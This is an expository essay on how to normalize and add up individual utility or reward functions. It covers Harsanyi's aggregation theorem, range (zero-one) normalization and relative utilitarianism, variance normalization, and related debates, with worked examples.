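# Normalization schemes for combining individual utility or reward functions

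## Why can't people's utilities simply be added up?

A utility function represents one person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers more. Economists, voting theorists and moral philosophers often want to combine several people's utility functions into one judgment for the group. An old proposal, the utilitarian one, is to add the numbers and choose the option with the highest total. Machine learning engineers face a related task when they combine several reward functions, whose values a system learns to make as large as possible. Adding the functions requires deciding how much one unit of each counts against one unit of another. A normalization is a rule for deciding this. Many utility functions represent the same person's preferences equally well, and a normalization picks one for each person to use in the sum.

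The main normalization rules set each person's best outcome to one and worst to zero, equalize the spread of everyone's utilities, or give a small common gain the same weight for everyone. These rules can lead the same group to different choices. A group needs such a rule because of where the utility numbers come from.

### From gambles to numbers

Suppose a person ranks three holidays, with Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam last. Any three numbers in the right order represent this ranking. For example, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could get 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 1 and 1,000. So we can't tell from the numbers whether Bangkok is almost as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam.

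The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the source of the example, explains how to get the missing information by asking about gambles, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. A questioner offers the person either Bangkok for certain or a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and varies the chance of Cardiff until the person has no preference between Bangkok and the lottery. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4, because the lottery's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

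Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works in general if the person's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms. In one common version there are four:

- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two gambles.
- *Transitivity*: the comparisons never run in a circle.
- *Independence*: mixing the same chance of a third gamble into two others does not change which of them is better.
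- *Continuity*: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

If a person's preferences meet these conditions, there is a function u, called a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, such that the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

The values 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff were arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have to be 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. The new function is u' = 4u + 1. Multiplying by a positive number a and adding a constant b, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, is called a positive affine transformation. It preserves every preference because the expected value of au + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so the gamble with the higher expected utility still has the higher one. Conversely, any two von Neumann-Morgenstern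 functions for the same preferences differ only by such a transformation.

Ratios of differences stay the same after the change. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) that these differences can also be observed in behaviour. Moving from A to A′ is a bigger gain for someone than moving from B to B′ exactly when that person prefers a coin toss between A′ and B to a coin toss between B′ and A.

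### Two people, two scales

Coin tosses like this, offered to one person at a time, can't show how Ann's gains compare with Bob's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two travellers who share the ranking above and the 3/4. For one of them the holidays might range from a living hell to a dream come true, and for the other from quite bad to bad. They have the same preferences over every gamble, so the same utility functions represent both of them and don't show the difference in intensity.

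When utilities are added, the arbitrary choice of units for each person can change which option has the highest total. Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing between a park and a library. Ann's utilities are 3 for the park and 0 for the library, and Bob's are 0 for the park and 2 for the library. The park has the higher total, 3 to 2. Doubling Bob's utilities is a positive affine transformation, so the new numbers represent exactly the same preferences, but the library now has the higher total, 4 to 3.

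### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a group should nonetheless add its members' utilities. His aggregation theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that each individual's preferences between gambles, and the group's, satisfy the expected-utility axioms. The second is that the group obeys the Pareto principle: if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it too.

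Take any von Neumann-Morgenstern functions u₁, …, uₙ for the n individuals and any such function U for the group. The theorem, in the strong-Pareto form of Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, is that there are positive weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that, for every gamble p,

U(p) = w₁u₁(p) + w₂u₂(p) + … + wₙuₙ(p) + c.

It is not obvious why the result should be a sum rather than a product or some less familiar function. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, work through an example with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's scale puts a coconut at 0 and a banana at 1. The group's scale puts coconuts for both at 0 and bananas for both at 1. The problem is to find the group utility of giving Ann an apple, which has utility a for her, and Bob a strawberry, which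 has utility s for him.

Two coin tosses illustrate why a group's utility is a sum of individual utilities. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. By the Pareto principle, the group must therefore be indifferent between the tosses. Since the group also follows expected utility, if the outcome where both get coconuts has value zero, the value of "apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob" must equal the value of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus the value of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob".

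When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann has a stake, so the group has to follow her preferences. She is indifferent between an apple for certain and a banana with probability *a*, so the apple is worth *aw* to the group, where *w* is the group utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Similarly, Bob's strawberry is worth *sv*, where *v* is the group utility of a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann, so the total is *aw* + *sv*.

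The theorem doesn't determine the weights w and v. Giving both Ann and Bob bananas has group utility 1, so w + v = 1, but a group with w = 0.5 satisfies every axiom, and so does a group with w = 0.99, which will nearly always side with Ann. The weights record how the group trades Ann's banana against Bob's, so choosing them requires the same comparison that Ann and Bob needed help with.

Karni and Weymark add the condition that for each person there is some pair of gambles about which everyone else is indifferent and that person is not. Then only one set of weights fits the group's preferences, but only relative to the utility functions one started with. Doubling Bob's function and halving his weight leaves the group's ranking unchanged. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this as an identification problem, because within expected utility theory nobody can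 separate a person's weight from that person's utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that one can instead build the weights into the scales and write the group's utility as a plain sum. So "everyone gets equal weight" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scales, and fixing the scales for a plain sum amounts to fixing the weights.

Nebel argues in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* that the theorem needs no comparisons of well-being between people if the weights are treated as constants with their own units, much as a price per kilo converts kilos into money. This may well be right as a reading of the theorem, but it doesn't determine what the weights should be.

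Amartya Sen and John Weymark have objected that Harsanyi's theorem has little to do with utilitarianism, because von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities need not measure well-being. The axioms constrain only which gambles a person prefers, and any increasing transformation of expected utility, such as its cube, ranks the gambles the same way. A utilitarian therefore need not treat the untransformed numbers as the amounts of good to add. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" had no single precise scale before decision theory offered one, so Harsanyi was free to adopt it. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply with a proof that if a classical utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes extends to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, then, given some technical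 assumptions, its well-being numbers must be von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Neither defence shows that people's utilities should be weighted equally, and Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism.

### The general form of a normalization

A normalization fills the gap with a rule. For each utility function u it computes a positive number s(u), the scale, and divides u by it. The group then chooses the option x with the highest value of

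u₁(x)/s(u₁) + u₂(x)/s(u₂) + … + uₙ(x)/s(uₙ).

In Harsanyi's terms, person i's weight is 1/s(uᵢ).

The scale has to meet one requirement, that s(au + b) = a × s(u) for every positive a and every b. Multiplying a person's utilities by a must multiply the scale by a, and adding a constant must leave the scale alone. Then it makes no difference which of a person's many utility functions one happened to start from, because

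(au + b)/s(au + b) = u/s(u) + b/(a × s(u)),

which is the same function as before plus a constant.

The gap between the best and the worst option meets the requirement. Ann's gap is 3 and Bob's is 2, so dividing each person's utilities by their own gap leaves each with exactly 1 at stake, and the park and the library tie. Doubling Bob's numbers also doubles his gap, so the tie remains. Any scale that depends only on these two options and treats both options alike produces a tie here. When there are just two options and no gambles beyond them, preferences contain no information about who cares more.

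Dividing by the highest utility fails because the result depends on where the scale's zero is. On the traveller's original scale of 0, 0.75 and 1, the highest value is 1, so the step from Amsterdam to Cardiff stays at 1. On the equivalent scale of 1, 4 and 5, dividing by 5 makes that step 0.8, so moving the zero would reduce the traveller's influence by a fifth.

The leftover constant does not affect which option has the highest total, as long as the same people exist under every option. Adding 10 to Bob's function adds 10 to the totals for both the park and the library. As Harsanyi observes, a utilitarian therefore has to compare differences in utility across people, but not levels, and for a fixed population maximizing the sum is equivalent to maximizing the average. The constant does matter when options differ in who exists, since adding 10 to everybody's function then adds more to the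 total of the option with more people. It also matters for rules other than summing, such as John Rawls's maximin principle, which requires a comparison of levels in the version that judges a society by the utility of its worst-off member.

A person who is indifferent between all the options needs separate treatment, because their utilities have no gap or spread, so many rules would set the scale to zero. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, leave such a utility function unchanged, since a constant function cannot affect the choice.

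### What a normalization may claim to do

Two people can agree on the formula but disagree about what they are using it to do. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish three aims and illustrate each with people, though their main interest is in weighing rival moral theories.

A normalization may be meant to show how utilities really compare. Someone who sets everybody's best outcome at one and worst at zero would then be asserting that the best outcome really is as far above the worst for Ann as it is for Bob. This is a bold claim, because any scale that depends only on a person's preferences gives identical results for people with identical preferences, and so rules out the case of the two travellers by assumption. Harsanyi thought that real comparisons exist, but that they depend on more than preferences. He held that how much someone gets out of a situation depends on their resources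 and on psychological characteristics shaped by upbringing, genes and experience. An observer's estimates of all this are meaningful, though they will often be wrong. If he is right, the range or spread of a person's preferences is at best indirect evidence of how their utility compares with other people's.

Or the rule may aim to weight people fairly, whatever the true comparison is. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that an accurate sum would let them dictate nearly everything. One might accept that the preferences are that strong and still scale them down. Karni and Weymark are unusually open that such a step is an ethical choice. They put everyone on a zero-to-one scale and acknowledge that this treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being even if they do not. They cite the economist Lionel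 Robbins, who held in 1938 that the postulate of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on ethical principle and not on scientific demonstration. The travellers are not a counterexample to a rule with this aim, though the one with more intense preferences may feel unfairly treated.

The remaining possibility is that no true comparison exists, and the rule supplies a convention so that people can reach an equitable agreement. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord mention range voting, in which every voter scores the options between the same two limits and the option with the highest total wins. Using this method doesn't require believing that two voters who give the same score feel equally strongly.

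The three authors do not choose between these aims, but they propose testing rival rules by the principle of equal say, which says that a normalization should give each party the same influence on the result, in some sense still to be made precise. They think the test clearly applies to a normalization meant as a fair weighting or as a convention. They disagree among themselves about whether it has any bearing on how moral theories really compare.

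## What happens when everyone's best outcome counts as one and worst as zero?

Range normalization, or the zero-one rule, moves the zero of each person's utility function to that person's worst option and divides by the gap between worst and best. For person i and option x, the normalized utility is

rᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − min uᵢ) / (max uᵢ − min uᵢ),

where min uᵢ and max uᵢ are the lowest and highest values of i's utility function. Everyone's worst option gets 0 and everyone's best gets 1. Relative utilitarianism is the rule that chooses the option with the highest total r₁(x) + … + rₙ(x).

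Suppose Ann and Bob, who could previously choose only a park or a library, can now also have a swimming pool. Ann's utilities are 3 for the park, 2 for the pool and 0 for the library. Bob's are 0, 1 and 2. Normalization turns them into these numbers:

| | Park | Pool | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 7/6 | 1 |

The pool wins, although it is nobody's favourite.

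The fractions can be read as probabilities in gambles. Ann is indifferent between the pool and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of the park and a 1/3 chance of the library. Bob is indifferent between the pool and a fair coin toss between the library and the park. So relative utilitarianism adds up people's chances of getting their favourite option instead of their least favourite. It counts a ten-percentage-point increase in Ann's chance the same as a ten-point increase in Bob's, and most of the disagreement about the rule is over whether a group should weigh them equally.

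### History

The idea has appeared many times, often without a source. In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) trace it to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who discussed it in 1951 and credited Abraham Kaplan, apparently from conversation. Luce and Raiffa described it in their 1957 textbook on game theory without crediting anyone. Later writers cite Isbell (1959), Schick (1971) or Cao's work on bargaining (1981). Kalai and Smorodinsky's 1975 bargaining rule uses similar scales but equalizes people's normalized utilities instead of maximizing their sum.

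Fleurbaey and Zuber add that one could date the idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose method of measuring utility already puts one option at 0 and another at 1. But those options are arbitrary reference points for a single person, and counting Ann's 1 the same as Bob's 1 is a further step.

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) gave the rule its name and a foundation in axioms. Dhillon and Mertens had proposed a set of axioms in 1993, which their 1996 paper *Relative utilitarianism an improved axiomatisation* largely superseded. Until then the rule had attracted mostly critics, including Arrow, Luce and Raiffa.

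### Weakening Arrow's condition

Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If such a method satisfies the Pareto principle and lets no single person dictate the result, it must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two.

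Relative utilitarianism violates the condition. In the table above, the park and the library tie. Suppose Ann hears that the pool will have slides and comes to like it twice as much as the park, so her utilities are 6 for the pool, 3 for the park and 0 for the library. Her normalized utility for the park falls from 1 to 1/2, and the library now beats the park by 1 to 1/2, even though neither Ann nor Bob has changed their mind about the park or the library.

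Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, note that Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility survives when everyone has von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences, so asking people about gambles as well as plain options doesn't save the independence condition. Dhillon and Mertens open their article with a passage in which Arrow concedes that this condition must go if comparisons between people have to rest on their preferences. Whether Ann prefers the park more strongly than Bob prefers the library can show up only in how each of them compares the two with other things.

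Dhillon and Mertens therefore weaken the condition, chiefly by removing the requirement that the group's preferences ignore how intense individual preferences are. They show that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the resulting axioms.

The weaker condition still treats some options as irrelevant, but far fewer. Dhillon (1995) states a version of it in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*. Suppose the town could also build a café, and everybody is indifferent between the café and the same lottery over the park, the pool and the library. The café is then redundant. If tastes change so that everyone now finds the café equivalent to some other lottery over these three, but their preferences among the three stay the same, the group's preferences among the three must also stay the same. The condition doesn't cover Ann's enthusiasm for the pool, because no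 lottery over the park and the library is as good as the pool for both her and Bob.

Such a condition might lead to the range because, if redundant options don't matter, a scale can't depend on how many options sit at each point between a person's best and worst. For one person considered alone, that leaves the interval from the worst utility to the best, and the natural size of an interval is its length. This is only the intuition, since other axioms have to ensure that a person's weight depends on that person alone.

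Börgers and Choo report that the 1999 proof relies partly on continuity, which requires, roughly, that small changes in people's preferences not cause jumps in the result. Without it, the other axioms would let a person's weight depend on how many others share their preferences. Dhillon thinks continuity has no clear ethical interpretation, which seems a fair complaint about an axiom in an argument for an ethical rule.

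The version of continuity also has to be intricate, because relative utilitarianism is discontinuous in places. Börgers and Choo give an example that fits Ann and Bob. Suppose the park is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, the library is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and the pool is worth 0.52 to Ann and 0.49 to Bob. The pool wins with a total of 1.01, against 1 for each of the others. As the pool's lead shrinks, the group's preferences over gambles stay the same, because totals of 1, 1.01 and 1 for the park, pool and library represent the same preferences as 1, 2 and 1. When the lead reaches zero, the group suddenly becomes indifferent between everything. Chichilnisky proved in 1985 that no continuous rule for such preferences can both treat people symmetrically and respect unanimity, so it would be unfair to hold this discontinuity against range normalization in particular.

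Dhillon's own derivation doesn't use continuity. It starts from an axiom called extended Pareto, which applies the Pareto principle to groups. For example, if a country is divided into two regions, each with a collective preference, and both regions find one lottery at least as good as another, the country must too. Together with the expected-utility axioms, this makes each person's weight depend only on that person's preferences. Anonymity, the requirement that swapping people's preferences leaves the result unchanged, then gives everyone the same formula for their weight, and the condition on redundant options makes that formula one divided by the range.

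Dhillon remarks that the argument begins with no comparisons between people and ends with full comparability. Dhillon thinks that if any single axiom introduces the comparisons, it must be anonymity, because anonymity rules out scaling different people's utilities differently.

Dhillon published this approach in 1998, but Börgers and Choo found errors in both the statement of the main result and its proof. They don't know whether the errors can be fixed. Dhillon's 1999 theorem with Mertens is a separate result. Börgers and Choo also proved their own theorem from axioms very similar to Dhillon's.

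### A planner's trade-offs

Börgers and Choo imagine a social planner who knows everyone's preferences, follows the expected-utility axioms and obeys the Pareto principle. One can infer how much each person counts from how much of Ann's chance of her best option the planner would give up to raise Bob's chance of his. In this trade, the probability Ann loses shifts to her worst option, while Bob's gain is taken from the probability of his worst.

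More exactly, find two lotteries p and q between which the planner is indifferent, where Ann prefers p, Bob prefers q and everybody else is indifferent. The planner's rate of exchange between Ann and Bob is then

(r_Ann(p) − r_Ann(q)) / (r_Bob(q) − r_Bob(p)) = w_Bob / w_Ann,

where the w's are the weights that Harsanyi's theorem attaches to the normalized utilities. Suppose the planner is indifferent between twenty percentage points for Ann and ten for Bob. The rate is 2, so this planner counts Bob twice as heavily as Ann. Under relative utilitarianism the rate is always 1.

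Harsanyi's theorem lets the planner change these rates whenever anyone's preferences change. The planner may give less weight to people with bad taste, or more to people with unusual preferences, to protect minorities. Börgers and Choo remove this freedom with three axioms.

*Separability* means that the rate between Ann and Bob depends only on their preferences. This rules out the special protection for minorities, because whether Ann is in a minority depends on everybody else. With at least three people, separability also implies that each person's weight depends only on their own preferences. This follows because the rate between Ann and a third person, Carol, equals the rate between Ann and Bob times the rate between Bob and Carol. Bob's preferences don't affect the rate between Ann and Carol, so we can hold them fixed. The first factor then depends only on Ann's preferences and the second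 only on Carol's.

*Invariance* concerns redundant options. Ann's front door could be green, blue or red, and only Ann cares which. She likes green best and red least, with blue in between. If she comes to like blue a little more, though still no more than green, the rate at which the planner trades off her interests against anyone else's must stay the same. Blue is redundant because everybody regards it as equivalent to some lottery between green and red, both before and after the change.

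Since Ann's weight depends only on her own preferences, we can calculate it while supposing that everyone else is indifferent among any three options we choose. If two of these are her best and worst options overall, the third can move anywhere between 0 and 1 on her scale without changing her weight. As long as the set of possible preferences is rich enough, moving one option at a time can turn any preferences Ann might have into any others. Her weight is therefore the same whatever she wants, so the planner can't penalize bad taste.

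Finally, *anonymity* requires the planner to treat people alike if they exchange preferences. The constant weights must then be equal, which makes the planner a relative utilitarian.

Of the three axioms, only invariance favours the range over other ways of scaling. A rule that divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation satisfies separability and anonymity but usually violates invariance, because moving blue towards green changes the standard deviation while the best and worst options stay where they are. Someone who thinks the options in between should affect a person's scale has no reason to accept invariance.

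The theorem also requires more than six times as many options as people, and it excludes cases where two people have exactly the same preferences. Börgers and Choo defend the first restriction with the example of the United States, which could probably design its income tax in far more ways than it has citizens. Whether a natural version of the theorem holds for all combinations of preferences is an open question.

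Börgers and Choo aim to show what choices by a planner would reveal that the planner is a relative utilitarian. They say the moral plausibility of the axioms is irrelevant to that purpose, and they don't offer any of this as an argument that planners *should* be relative utilitarians.

### Impartiality between two people

Karni and Weymark need only one ethical assumption, Impartiality, which they add to Harsanyi's axioms. It applies when one person prefers lottery p to lottery q, another prefers q to p, and everyone else is indifferent. If the two people's preferences are equally strong, the group is indifferent between p and q.

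A person's strength of preference for p over q can be defined as r(p) − r(q), the difference between the two normalized utilities. If Ann finds p as good as a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst, then r(p) is 0.7. If she finds q as good as a 60% chance of her best outcome and a 40% chance of her worst, then r(q) is 0.6, and her strength of preference for p over q is 0.1.

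The proof that the weights must be equal is short. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the normalized utilities. Suppose Ann prefers p to q, Bob prefers q to p with equal strength, and nobody else cares. Impartiality makes the group indifferent, so the weighted gain and the weighted loss must cancel:

w_Ann × (r_Ann(p) − r_Ann(q)) = w_Bob × (r_Bob(q) − r_Bob(p)).

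The two differences in brackets are equal and not zero, so w_Ann = w_Bob. The same goes for every other pair of people.

To show that a suitable p and q exist for each pair of people, Karni and Weymark use the condition that everyone has some pair of gambles that matters to them alone. Suppose Ann's two gambles differ by 0.3 on her scale and Bob's differ by 0.2 on his. Mixing a one-third chance of Ann's worse gamble into her better one reduces her difference to 0.2. Now let a coin toss decide whether Ann's pair or Bob's is used. Under p, heads gives Ann's mixture and tails gives Bob's worse gamble. Under q, heads gives Ann's worse gamble and tails gives Bob's better one. Ann prefers p by 0.1, Bob prefers q by 0.1, and everyone else is indifferent.

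The theorem answers a criticism of Harsanyi by Mongin and d'Aspremont, who thought it impossible to derive equal weights without comparing what the group would do under different sets of individual preferences. Karni and Weymark need only one set, but their result depends on how they define the strength of a preference, which they measure on a scale set by each person's own best and worst outcomes. Impartiality requires equal treatment of equally strong preferences, and this definition determines which preferences are equally strong. If strength were measured in standard deviations instead, the same proof would give equal weights to utilities with equal standard deviations.

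Karni and Weymark give three reasons for using their definition rather than taking, say, the square root of one person's difference and the cube of another's. First, a difference in probability is a natural measure of intensity. Second, von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are easy to compute with, since the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its prizes. Third, if two opposed claims are equally strong, they remain so when one mixes q into p, which isn't true with the square root and the cube.

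Karni and Weymark call these arguments contentious. Even if accepted, the arguments mostly support using von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities rather than some distortion of them. Dividing a person's utilities by any positive number leaves ease of computation and the behaviour of mixtures unchanged, so neither is a reason to divide by the range. To justify dividing by the range, Karni and Weymark rely on the ethical postulate that everyone counts as having the same capacity for well-being. They say their theorem isn't a compelling argument for relative utilitarianism, and they mention that adding an option can reverse the group's ranking of two others. Peitler and Schlag (2023) also study this dependence on which options are available.

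Two earlier derivations use the best and worst outcomes even more directly. In 1998, Karni assumed that a gamble between a person's best and worst outcomes, with a given chance of the best, has the same utility for everyone. The planner must then be indifferent about which of two people gets the better of two such gambles.

The title of Uzi Segal's 2000 article on dividing a bundle of resources, *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad*, states a principle that can fix the weights. If people care only about their own share, giving everything to Ann puts her at 1 and everyone else at 0, so her dictatorship is worth w_Ann to the group, and Bob's is worth w_Bob. If all dictatorships are equally bad, the weights must be equal.

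### A dollar for the rich and a dollar for the poor

Luce and Raiffa argued against such assumptions with an example in which a rich person and a poor person each gamble over one dollar. If winning or losing the dollar is all that can happen, the zero-one rule assigns 1 to winning and 0 to losing for both of them. A planner with one dollar to give away would then be indifferent about who gets it, although most people would think it matters more to the poor person.

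Defenders of the rule can accept this. According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, Isbell and Segal both answered by defending the rule on grounds of fairness. They argued that everyone's best outcome should count the same in the group's decision, and likewise everyone's worst, without claiming anything about how much people enjoy their best outcomes.

This answers the objection that the rule gets people's feelings wrong, but it leaves open whether the stipulation is fair. The example is awkward on that question too, since many ideas of fairness would favour the poor person. The better defence in this case is probably that one dollar is too narrow a basis for anybody's scale. If the scales ran from destitution to great wealth, a dollar would move the poor person further than the rich one, provided that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they have.

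A wider scale may have no best outcome to put at 1. Fleurbaey and Zuber note that this happens when the outcomes are levels of income and people always want more. The philosopher Matthew Adler has proposed using a poverty line as the upper point instead, but Fleurbaey and Zuber think this has odd results. Someone very averse to risk gains a lot of utility from the first bit of income and little from the last bit before the poverty line. So a small transfer to that person just below the line can count for less than the same transfer to a less risk-averse person just above it.

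### Hausman's argument

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks that fairness is the wrong ground on which to defend the rule. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that anyone who identifies well-being with the satisfaction of preferences is committed to the zero-one rule as a matter of logic. On this view of well-being, a preference is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whatever the person feels about it. Hausman's argument runs as follows:

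1. If well-being is preference satisfaction, the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare the well-being of different people.
2. The zero-one rule gives unfair results.
3. A view of well-being that doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons is untenable.

It follows that well-being isn't preference satisfaction.

Most of the article defends the claim that no other comparison is possible. Suppose we know only how two people rank the possible outcomes. We could say that a person's preferences are fully satisfied at the top of their ranking and not satisfied at all at the bottom, but we couldn't compare two people who are both somewhere in the middle. Counting the options each person ranks below their own outcome won't work, because there is no unique way to divide the world into options, and once we include lotteries there are infinitely many.

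Arrow suggested asking whether it is better to be Ira in one situation or Jill in another. Hausman replies that the answer has to be somebody's preference, and that nobody's preference can settle the comparison. Whether Ira is better off than Jill doesn't depend on what bystanders prefer. If a bystander would rather be Ira *because* Ira is better off, the preference depends on the comparison it was supposed to explain.

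Utilities derived from gambles help compare people only if they have an upper and a lower limit. Without limits, everyone is infinitely far from both the top and the bottom of the scale. With limits, the zero-one rule measures how far up the scale each person is. The relevant scale covers everything the person has ever conceived of, not just the options available on a given occasion.

Hausman defends treating the two ends as equal for everyone. He argues that if Ira and Jill are both at the very bottom, neither has any preference satisfied, so Jill can't have less satisfaction than Ira. Anyone who insists that Jill's worst is lower than Ira's must have another idea of well-being in mind, such as how much she suffers. Likewise, the preference view, taken literally, makes the two travellers equally well off in Amsterdam, because they have identical preferences even though their feelings differ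 in intensity.

Hausman accepts that such verdicts are hard to believe. The rule implies, for instance, that being good at imagining bliss makes people worse off, because their best conceivable outcome is further above their actual lives. Sen, Rawls, Hammond and Griffin had raised similar objections to the rule. Hausman uses them against the view that well-being is preference satisfaction, because that view leads to the rule. Commenting on a summary of Hausman's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that raising a bacterium from its worst state to its best would count as much as doing the same for a human. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally.

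Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* (1996) disputes two of the three steps. She holds that Hausman's arguments fail to show that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preference satisfaction between people. She also argues that if unacceptable comparisons were enough to refute a view of well-being, they would count against other plausible views too, so the argument would give us no reason to abandon preference satisfaction in particular.

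Another reply to Hausman is that other normalizations exist. One can scale people's utilities by their spread, as MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest, or make a small gain at the poverty line count the same for everyone, as Fleurbaey and Zuber do. Hausman has an answer to this.

Those rules give some people's best outcomes higher values than others'. Anyone who takes these values to measure preference satisfaction has to explain how one fully satisfied person can be more satisfied than another.

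Other rules are a bigger problem for those who defend the zero-one rule as fair. Scaling by the spread also applies one formula to everybody, and Sen objected that treating people symmetrically doesn't single out the zero-one rule. Isbell and Segal therefore need a reason why fairness should depend only on the two ends of each person's scale. A single extreme option can stretch that scale and reduce the weight of all the person's other preferences, as when an absolutist about lying has to consider deceiving a murderer at the door.

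## What does it mean to equalize the spread of people's utilities?

A scale can also take account of the options between someone's best and worst. Variance normalization does this by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the usual statistical measure of how far a set of numbers spreads out. To calculate it, take the person's average utility over all the options and find how far each option lies above or below that average. Square these deviations, average the squares to get the variance, and take the square root. With n options that count equally,

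μ = (u(x₁) + … + u(xₙ)) / n

σ² = ((u(x₁) − μ)² + … + (u(xₙ) − μ)²) / n,

where μ is the average, σ² the variance and σ the standard deviation. The normalized utility of option x is (u(x) − μ)/σ, which statisticians call a z-score. Everyone's normalized utilities then have a variance of 1.

Doubling someone's utilities has to double the number their utilities are divided by, but it multiplies the variance by four. Some informal accounts are therefore wrong to say that we should divide by the variance itself.

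Ann gives the park, the pool and the library utilities of 3, 2 and 0, which have a standard deviation of about 1.25. Bob gives them 0, 1 and 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.82. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation and adding the results gives 2.41 for the park, 2.83 for the pool and 2.45 for the library. Subtracting the averages first wouldn't change the ranking. The pool still wins, but the library now narrowly beats the park, which it tied with under the zero-one rule. This happens because the pool is in the middle of Bob's scale but nearer the top of Ann's, which makes her standard deviation slightly larger relative to her range and so lowers her weight.

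The standard deviation has several relatives, which also depend on the options in between:

| Scale | Definition | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | best minus worst | 3 | 2 |
| Max-mean | best minus average | 1.33 | 1 |
| Mean-min | average minus worst | 1.67 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | root of the average squared deviation from the average | 1.25 | 0.82 |
| Mean absolute difference | average gap between two options drawn at random, possibly the same one twice | 1.33 | 0.89 |
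| Mean absolute deviation from the median | average distance from the middle option | 1 | 0.67 |

The choice depends only on the ratio between Ann's number and Bob's. This ratio is 1.33 for max-mean, 1.67 for mean-min and 1.53 for the standard deviation. It is 1.5 for the other three scales, which always give the same ratio when there are three options of equal weight but can give different ratios when there are four.

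Max-mean and mean-min first appeared in arguments against the zero-one rule. Sen pointed out that one could just as fairly set everyone's worst option to 0 and make everyone's utilities add up to 1. This is equivalent to mean-min normalization if everyone faces the same number of options, n, because the sum of a person's utilities is then n times the gap between their average and worst. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why one shouldn't equalize the gap between average and best instead. Both thought the choice between such rules was arbitrary. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord introduce the other three measures of spread and argue that the choice isn't arbitrary, because some rules come closer than others to giving everyone an equal say.

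### Moral theories in place of people

Most of their argument concerns a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person has a credence, or degree of belief, in each theory, for instance 60% in utilitarianism and 40% in a Kantian view. Each theory has a function that measures how strong the reasons for each option are, and this function, like a utility function, has an arbitrary zero and unit. They propose normalizing the functions, multiplying each by the credence in its theory, and choosing the option with the highest total. Formally, a 60–40 split in credence works like a group in which six people have one set of preferences and four have another, so the same mathematics applies to combining people's utilities.

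An example about populations shows why the three authors want theories to have an equal say. Average utilitarianism judges a world by the average well-being of the people in it, and total utilitarianism by the sum. One might calibrate the two on worlds with only one person, where they agree. But in a world of eight billion people, making one person a unit better off is then worth 1 under total utilitarianism and one eight-billionth under average utilitarianism. Someone almost certain of the average view would still have to follow the total view in nearly every decision about population. Calibrating on worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people would instead make the average view dominate.

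The case for an equal say is in one respect stronger for people than for theories. A critic can object that nobody can be unfair to a theory, and that if a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. But people can be treated unfairly, although whether fairness requires an equal say may be a moral question.

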